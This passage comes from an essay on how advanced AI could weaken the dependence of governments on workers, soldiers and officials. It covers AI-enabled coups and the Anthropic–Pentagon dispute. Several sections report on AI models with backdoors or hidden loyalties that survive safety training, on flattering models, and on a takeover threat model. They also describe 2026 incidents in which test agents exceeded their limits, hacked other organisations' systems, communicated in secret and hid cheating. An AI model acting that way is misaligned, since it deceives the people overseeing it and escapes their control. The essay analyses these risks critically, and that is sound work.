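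Revenue therefore falls from $100 to about $87. At today's scale that is a loss of about $700 billion a year, on top of a deficit that was about $1.8 trillion in 2025. Revenue would fall by about 21 percent if the rate for capital were 10 cents, and by about 6 percent if it were 20 cents. An economy about 15 percent larger would make up the loss in the middle case, and AI able to do half of all paid work would probably bring at least that much growth.

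The sources of revenue change more than the total. Labour's share of federal revenue drops from 71 percent to about 41 percent. The payroll taxes that fund pensions halve, so Congress would have to find other money for pensions or cut them. But a government that got two-fifths of its revenue from workers would still have a strong interest in their prosperity. It would take far more automation than this to make Washington as independent of its people as an oil monarchy is.

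Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, expect a squeeze on public finances for similar reasons, since governments tax labour more heavily than capital. They reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that any government could raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly taxable income from work shrinks as taxes rise. If α is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, the limit is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 percent of GDP. If α rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.3 / 1.15, or 26 percent. The federal government now collects about 17 percent of GDP from all sources, so in principle it could still fund itself by taxing workers if their share of income halved, but only at rates they would hate. Taxing AI companies or consumption, as some people have proposed, would be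 easier.

### Jobs and wages in late 2026

AI has not yet changed much of this. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

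The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, is 19 percent below that of their peers. They put the gap at 13 percent in the first version of the study, a year earlier.

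Some of the gap may have other causes, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. But the gap has grown since then, which makes those causes less convincing as the whole explanation. The researchers found no widespread displacement. People in their early twenties in a few occupations also pay a small part of any country's taxes, so even severe job losses among them would hardly affect government revenue.

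Labour's share of income has been falling since well before these systems existed. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, cites estimates that it dropped from about 64 percent of American national income in the postwar decades to about 58 percent later. By a different measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in American businesses outside farming received about 54 percent of output in 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues, using a third measure, describe the share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Economists have blamed the decline on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, and it is too early to say how much AI has added.

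### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI itself from building useful products and from getting people and organisations to use them, which is slower. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took nearly 40 years. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores are a good measure of whether AI can do a whole job, and they expect many people to move into supervising AI systems.

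AI has improved very quickly since the essay appeared. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released two months before the essay. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

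Over roughly the same period, adoption by firms rose by a few percentage points. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this gap between what AI can do and what organisations get from it.

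AI companies are an exception. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. An AI company has unusual skill and motivation to use AI, and merged code is only one part of its work. Still, Anthropic reorganised that part in little more than a year, and other companies may follow once AI systems need less expert handling. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come largely from people having to learn and reorganise, and AI might eventually help with both.

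Slower change would leave more time for the kind of bargaining that helped English lords and tenants adjust after the Black Death. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Unemployed voters or an indebted government might well interrupt it. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, adds that some earlier technologies made workers more productive, which gave them more bargaining power, and that this could happen again.

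But slow change can be painful too. Irwin and colleagues point to Engels' Pause, the roughly 40 years from 1790 when output per worker in Britain grew rapidly while real wages stagnated. It ended around the time of the Swing riots.

### Voters without bargaining power

The main reply to Garfinkel, Drago and Laine is that people who lose their jobs keep the vote. Boix argues that elections push governments to respond when economic change hurts many voters, because a party that ignores them risks losing to one that does not. When unskilled workers filled the early factories, wages were low, and voting was limited to well-off men or did not exist. By the middle of the twentieth century, nearly all adults in the rich democracies could vote, and both socialist and conservative parties supported a welfare state. But workers' skills had also become more valuable by then, so the effect of votes cannot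 be separated from the effect of bargaining power in this history.

Retired people are a better test, because they no longer work and cannot strike, but most of them vote. In the United States, Social Security and Medicare make up more than a third of federal spending, and few politicians dare to propose cutting them. This is hard to explain if governments invest only in people who bring a return.

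Pensioners do have advantages that a permanently jobless majority would lack. Younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and most retired people paid into the system for decades. Taxes on more than 150 million workers also cover most of the cost of pensions. A jobless majority would have to take its income from a much smaller group, the owners of AI, who could spend heavily to resist.

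Whether those owners accepted the result would depend on how much they stood to lose. In Boix's account, people tolerate losing an election when they would lose less under the winners' policies than by imposing a dictatorship. Inequality makes the rich less tolerant, since voters then demand more redistribution, but economic growth makes them more tolerant, as Przeworski and Limongi also thought. The rich are also more tolerant when they can move their wealth out of a government's reach, because they have less to fear from voters. A company cannot move a data centre, but it can copy its AI model to another country in hours. Boix expects democracy to suffer most in poorer countries, which could lose their factories to automated plants in rich countries before they have built strong institutions.

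Garfinkel's theory is also better at explaining why elites granted the vote than how they would take it away, since the parties that grow up around elections defend the vote. No rich democracy in Przeworski and Limongi's study fell, but all of them depended on their workers, so the study doesn't show whether democracy would survive in the case Garfinkel has in mind, where governments no longer need workers. Kuwait and Qatar grew rich without depending on their citizens' labour, and did not become democracies.

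People can also keep the right to vote while their votes lose effect. Germany's unemployed could vote in 1930, yet Brüning cut their benefits by emergency decree after parliament had rejected his programme. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a less visible version, in which elected politicians no longer understand the systems that carry out their decisions. In both cases, voters depend on people inside the state to give their votes effect.

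## AI in place of soldiers and officials

The people who work for a state can also stop its leader. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly, which had the legal power to cancel the declaration. Assembly staff blocked the doors with furniture while a crowd gathered outside. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and their commander later testified that he had not carried out Yoon's order to drag the members out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to cancel it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it cited the soldiers' passive conduct as one reason the Assembly had been able to vote.

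A president with machine soldiers might not meet this resistance. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. AI could do the fighting, administration and production for which rulers now depend on other people. They make no claim about how many leaders would want this, but they think the most plausible person to do it is someone who starts out seeking much more modest power.

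They mean AI that is better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they wrote that such AI was far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years.

They also estimate how many copies of such a system a company could run. By 2030 the largest AI company may have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs about 2 × 10^15 calculations a second. If the chips are busy 40 percent of the time, together they perform roughly 10^23 calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed as much computation as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Even a million copies working around the clock would put in as many hours as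 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks, about twice the civilian workforce of the US federal government. Those hours might not add up to a working government, since much of an official's job is dealing with other people.

### How officials and soldiers restrain a ruler

Some of the most important limits on rulers are not written in any constitution. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* points out that employees may refuse an unethical task or tell the public about it, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. A fully automated institution would lose these restraints. *AI-enabled power grabs*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and global risks, makes the same point about mutiny, which has sometimes stopped unlawful orders. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal view, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that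 states may soon no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

These restraints can work even when nearly everyone obeys. Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 200 officials, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it to a judge or a journalist. The chance that all 200 stay silent is 0.98 to the 200th power, or less than 2 percent. If AI did the work of 190 of them, the chance that the other ten all stay silent would be about 82 percent, even though none of them had become more loyal. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a plan that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret.

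Copies of one AI model also behave more alike than people do. Some of a thousand soldiers will hesitate if ordered to shoot, but a thousand copies of the same model will either nearly all obey or nearly all refuse. This uniformity could make machines a better safeguard than soldiers, many of whom did fire in Beijing in 1989. Whether it does depends on who decides how the model responds to unlawful orders, and on whether anyone can secretly change that decision.

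Officials also restrain a government by using their judgement in individual cases, but governments began to replace some of this judgement with software long before modern AI. From 2016 Australia's welfare agency used an ordinary computer program to compare people's benefits with their tax records and demand repayments. Staff had checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the program could handle 20,000 a week. Its method was unlawful because it assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Some employees objected, but the demands no longer needed an employee's approval. The courts could still restrain the government, but this took several years. It abandoned the method in 2019, when it faced defeat in court, after claiming about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

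### AI that obeys one leader

Davidson and colleagues call AI "singularly loyal" if it serves one person or a small group ahead of the law. They worry most about the armed forces. A powerful head of state could push for military systems that follow his commands even when they are illegal, and competition with other countries could lead generals to accept these systems without proper safeguards.

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed a single person would remove the uncertainty that has defeated many coups, including the one in Moscow in August 1991, because the machines would not wait to see what the others did. A leader could also do without the people who had helped him to power, and would have less reason to share wealth or influence with them.

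Similar changes could take place in government offices. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as at least 170,000 informers. The state had to pay and supervise its employees, and any of them could lose faith in it. AI could read reports and listen to recordings in their place. Davidson and colleagues expect loyal systems of this kind to help an elected leader censor opponents and gradually remove the limits on his power.

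Even a ruler with few formal limits depends on officials to tell him what is happening. The *Los Angeles Times* opinion column *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials withhold bad news from Xi Jinping, sometimes invent good news, and put off decisions until he gives explicit instructions. AI that did the officials' work might solve this problem, but only if its reports were accurate. Companies train AI models partly on what users like, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was too flattering. A ruler who rewarded agreeable answers could end up as badly informed as before, with no official left who might risk correcting him.

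### Hidden loyalties

An AI system might also appear to serve the public while working for somebody else, as a human spy does. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source of such hidden loyalties, especially if they have already replaced many of their employees with AI. Fewer people would then be able to notice. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next, and eventually into systems that a government buys.

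Inspection is the safeguard most at risk. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet reliably read its aims from them. Inspectors mostly have to test how it behaves, and they will miss anything it does only in situations they didn't think to test.

Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment from January 2024 as evidence that AI systems could be given hidden loyalties. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one form of it taught the models to hide the behaviour better. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden response to a fixed signal can survive safety training. It is weaker evidence for hidden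 loyalties, because a loyal system would have to advance someone's interests in situations its makers had not foreseen, without any of its many users noticing.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Courts, journalists and opposition parties can resist a government partly because they can hire lawyers and experts about as good as the government's. They could no longer hire comparable help if a few executives or officials kept the strongest AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think security worries could give leaders a reason to restrict access. They also expect that once AI can do AI research better than people, the leading developer could pull far ahead of its rivals.

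Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, expects competition to prevent this. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that competition among several companies makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the danger further. He would like people to use one developer's AI systems to check another's. He also thinks proposals to keep AI under tight control could concentrate power, although he says he would reconsider if a single model could pose a material risk of human extinction.

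Competition probably protects the public better against a company than against a government. A chief executive whose rivals have equally good systems has little advantage, but a head of government may have legal authority over all the companies in the country. Davidson and colleagues think a single dominant project would make a coup much more likely, but they still see a serious risk if several companies are about equally advanced. Naam's case also depends on rivals staying close behind the leader even after AI takes over most of the research, and nobody has yet observed whether they would.

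### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The paper appeared on the online forum LessWrong, where the author uses the name nonplus, and in Forethought's newsletter.

That figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century. It also assumes that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were a 70 percent chance of superintelligence this century and a 60 percent chance of solving alignment if it arrives, the 23 percent would become just under 10 percent overall. The estimate leaves out cases in which AI systems act against everybody's wishes.

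Most of the risk in this estimate involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates this risk lower mainly because a government can see when a company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

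The numbers come from the author's gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose mistakes in reasoning, but it does not add evidence. If a route has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the whole route has a 12.5 percent chance. With 40 percent for each step the total is 6.4 percent, and with 60 percent it is 21.6 percent. Few people could say with confidence which of these inputs was right. The author therefore gives wide ranges, and the 23 percent is better read as a claim that the danger is neither remote nor inevitable.

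The order of the routes may be more useful than the total, but it is disputed. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* notes that researchers disagree about whether a company leader or a head of state is the greater danger. The estimate for company leaders relies on governments noticing what companies do, so it should rise if companies can hide their most capable systems or if officials come to depend on AI that those companies supply. Closer government supervision would lower the estimate, but might also make it easier for a head of government to work with a company.

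One reason for optimism, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, is that most of today's powerful people would also lose out if a handful of others took control. Senators, generals, billionaires and rival executives have considerable means of protecting what they have. But French nobles also had a great deal to lose in 1789, and they could not agree on how to save it. Hadshar acknowledges that research on power concentration is at an early stage.

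### AI systems that answer to nobody

In all these scenarios, somebody stays in control of the AI. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a plotter might rely on systems that only appear to obey him. His coup might then succeed for a while before the systems took power themselves. Some researchers think AI could take power without any human plotter.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, described this danger in three public lectures in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

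Companies reward AI models in training for scoring well on tasks, and he argues that this produces systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more skilfully. He expects AI to speed up AI research, which could soon lead to billions of agents that think faster than people and do almost everything better. In his view, such agents could be strong enough to overthrow a government if they tried, and no existing method can reliably ensure that they won't.

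In 2026, AI agents being tested ignored the limits set for them and broke into other organisations' computers, most notably at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would. The important differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the same events that the agents acted of their own volition. It accepts that they hacked into databases, communicated in secret and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Christiano's argument doesn't need the agents to have desires in the human sense, because a system that seeks a high score by harmful means is dangerous either way. But the article is right to ask for the steps between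 breaking into a database and governing a country, because a takeover would take far more planning than cheating on a test and would meet far more resistance.

Christiano says that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes for better odds because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast. He also says that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events supports any particular number, which is close to the sceptics' own complaint. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the interviewer, Patel, reporting another of Christiano's figures, a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The chance that such a system actually overthrows a government must be lower.

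Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks people should keep control of AI and that AI could help them do so. As Mowshowitz explains in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants trustworthy systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that no untrustworthy system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Barak does not expect this to succeed on the present course. Mowshowitz objects that it would require limiting the pace of progress, which he knows of no good way to do.

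People might also hand over control willingly. Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other AI companies object to a view they say is common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give superintelligent systems some power to make decisions. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejects the idea of a handover. If officials came to defer to AI because it was usually right, they might lose the knowledge and confidence to overrule it when it was wrong.

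### Robots, supplies and legitimacy

Anyone who wanted to rule by machine would still need machines that work outdoors, in bad weather, for months at a time. In late 2026 no robot can do all the work of an infantryman. Drones need batteries, spare parts and people to repair them, and data centres need electricity and chips, most of which come from a few factories in Taiwan. The workers who maintain a robot army could stop it by going on strike, which is the danger that worried the German generals in 1932.

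Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader might not have to replace a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They also assume that robots would do the repairs in the long run. But if AI learns desk work before manual work, analysts and clerks will lose their bargaining power years before electricians and mechanics do. During those years, a government could do without many of its officials but still not survive a strike at its power stations.

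Legitimacy is a harder obstacle to dismiss. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that the rest of the government and important businesses may refuse to cooperate after a military coup. Even if machines had emptied South Korea's Assembly building for Yoon, judges, banks and foreign governments would still have had to decide whether to treat his orders as law. A ruler can threaten people into compliance, but he may not be able to make them lend, invest or give honest advice.

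This obstacle matters less to a leader who never announces a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson distinguishes seizing an existing army or building a new armed force from democratic backsliding, which can leave judges and officials without a clear moment to refuse. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an even quieter outcome, in which voters grow rich and elect whoever offers them the most, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Most people would regard that government as legitimate, so the need for legitimacy would not prevent this outcome.

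### Armies and offices in late 2026

Most armed forces use AI to help people rather than replace them. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses AI to pick out objects in images and suggest targets, and NATO bought a version of it in 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors access to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. The United States still has around 1.3 million troops on active duty. Under Pentagon policy, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can change that policy without Congress's approval.

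Ukraine has gone further because it is short of infantry. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only ground robots and drones. This moved soldiers out of danger, but the attack still needed dozens of them to control the machines from a distance and others to prepare and repair them. Some drones can now steer themselves over the last stretch to a target even when jamming cuts off their radio link, but people usually choose the target.

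In government offices, AI mostly drafts text, summarises documents and answers questions from the public. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025 and said it would oversee public contracts, but the decree made Rama responsible for it. Governments everywhere still need people to collect taxes, run courts and keep records. Exclusive access to the strongest systems is therefore the nearest of the three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe. It requires a company or an agency to keep its best AI to itself, whereas the other two require governments and armies to replace people with AI first.

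### Applying the four questions

Rulers in late 2026 still need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and increasingly of AI companies too. Once AI can keep an office running without its staff, the staff can no longer block an illegal order by refusing to work. This may happen before anybody notices, because governments have good reasons to automate one task at a time and no single decision would end the need for staff.

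Replacing soldiers with machines could take decades, since an army takes years to buy a new fleet of vehicles. But an army can update the vehicles' software overnight, so whose orders the machines obey could change in a day. Slow replacement would give legislatures time to act, but they would have to do so before the machines were in service.

A leader about to gain such machines would find it hard to make a believable promise to those he is replacing. He could tell his generals that they will keep their posts and influence, but they could not hold him to it once he no longer needed them. Because of this commitment problem, plans to automate an army could provoke a conventional coup by officers who expect to lose their power, as the plotters of 1991 did. The officers would still have to trust one another, and many such plots fail for lack of trust.

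Existing institutions have some tools. Legislatures control military budgets in most democracies, courts can rule on unlawful orders, and procurement officials can insist on buying from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues also argue that leaders have reason to agree on protections now, while none of them knows who would end up in control. However, the law is mostly written for orders that a person receives and can refuse. Soldiers in many countries have a duty to disobey a plainly criminal order, but nobody has settled how that duty should apply to a machine, or who should write the rules that would replace it. At present the companies that train the models hold much of the power to write those rules, and a government that wants different ones has to bargain with them.

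## The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, the department barred it as a supplier, and the company sued. It was the first open contest between a leading AI company and a state over the state's own use of the technology.

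American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists these among the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

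### The two exceptions

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The military could not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person's approval, or for mass surveillance of Americans. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for the Congressional Research Service, quotes the company as saying that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

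Anthropic also argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. For instance, American agencies can often buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could track everyone in that data, while human analysts could track only a few, so a promise to obey the law might not rule out mass surveillance.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want Claude for either purpose, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. So the dispute was mainly about who would decide. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private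 production, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

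That last ban was the most dangerous to Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the company's annualized revenue of $14 billion in mid-February. But many of its customers also sell to the military, as do Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power. Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

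### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she struck down one designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what users ask once the department has installed it. Anthropic's two limits existed only as contract terms. Michael also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard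 to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority held that the Washington statute requires no hostile intent.

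The judges also read the events differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, while Lin attributed it to the company's public criticism. Michael's memorandum mentions both, but it gives the criticism enough weight to make Lin's reading more convincing.

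Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. The majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates. That is true of every AI company, so the same reasoning could apply to any that refuses a Pentagon demand.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but it may not order its suppliers to end all their other business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government has opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

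### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity organisations and Fable 5 for the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, probably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models.

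The government had kept Anthropic's best products off the market worldwide for 18 days without going to court first. Yet other parts of the government wanted those products. In April, officials had met Amodei to discuss working together on an earlier version of Mythos, which can find weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

### A check on the state or a limit on democracy?

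The dispute showed that the government could exclude Anthropic and restrict its sales, but that the company could still refuse, sue and keep growing. The day after Trump's order, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store. By May the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But Anthropic needed judges to stop the government from frightening away its customers, and a company in a country without independent courts could not have held out like this.

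One reading is that Anthropic acted as a private check on the state. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse unlawful orders, the companies that supply it could take over part of that role. The check is fragile, though, because the government can turn to competitors, much as an employer can hire replacement workers during a strike. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems.

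Some limits may survive the competition. OpenAI bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and says its Pentagon contracts reflect this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If they do, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it punished Anthropic for requesting. But in a leaked memorandum, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing how the contracts define these uses and who checks compliance.

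On the opposite reading, an unelected company tried to limit an elected government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The next company to set conditions might refuse to help defend an ally, and people who admired Anthropic's stand would have little reason to object to the method.

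The strength of this objection depends on how easily the government can switch suppliers. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor, and the department planned to have its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the government can replace a supplier in about seven months, that supplier does not have a veto, but a company with no close rival would nearly have one.

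### Could a company outgrow its government?

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks such a company could emerge. She argues that armies and police will need AI to defend against other people's AI, just as police need cars to chase criminals in cars. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability. If research ran at twenty times today's speed, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

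*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes two ways the leading company might then overpower its government. It could sell the government AI secretly loyal to the company, or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. To prevent this, Cotra is considering rules that would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to verify compliance with both rules.

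The events of June are evidence that no company is close to this position. Anthropic had one of the strongest models in the world and switched it off within days of a government order. Its offices, staff and bank accounts are within reach of American law, and a data centre is hard to hide or defend. But Cotra's argument concerns a later period, when officials might not know what a company had built or might depend on the company to tell them. The order worked because Commerce knew about the models, which Anthropic had released.

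### The case for and against nationalisation

A reader who replied to Cotra thought it more likely that governments would take over AI companies, fully or partly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would run some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could protect such technology from foreign spies or be trusted with the power it would bring. Congress did something similar in 1946, when it put nuclear technology under a civilian government commission instead of leaving it to private companies.

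Public ownership would also settle the complaint about unelected executives. A government that owned the leading project could slow it down without losing customers to a competitor, though it could not so easily slow down projects abroad.

Nationalisation would guard against a disloyal company, but it would rely entirely on the government's good behaviour. The main argument against it is that it would give the head of government the strongest AI along with the army and police. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth and sue him because it was a separate organisation with its own income, whereas the director of a government laboratory who refused would probably lose the job that day. Nationalisation could also create the single dominant project that worries Davidson and colleagues.

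A government takeover of Anthropic would also face legal and practical obstacles. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners, and Anthropic's investors now value it at more than a trillion dollars. Researchers who disliked the takeover could resign. A president might find it easier to control companies through contracts, export orders and threats, as happened in 2026. This could concentrate power almost as much as ownership would, and it would not need a vote in Congress.

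### A state that is too strong or too weak

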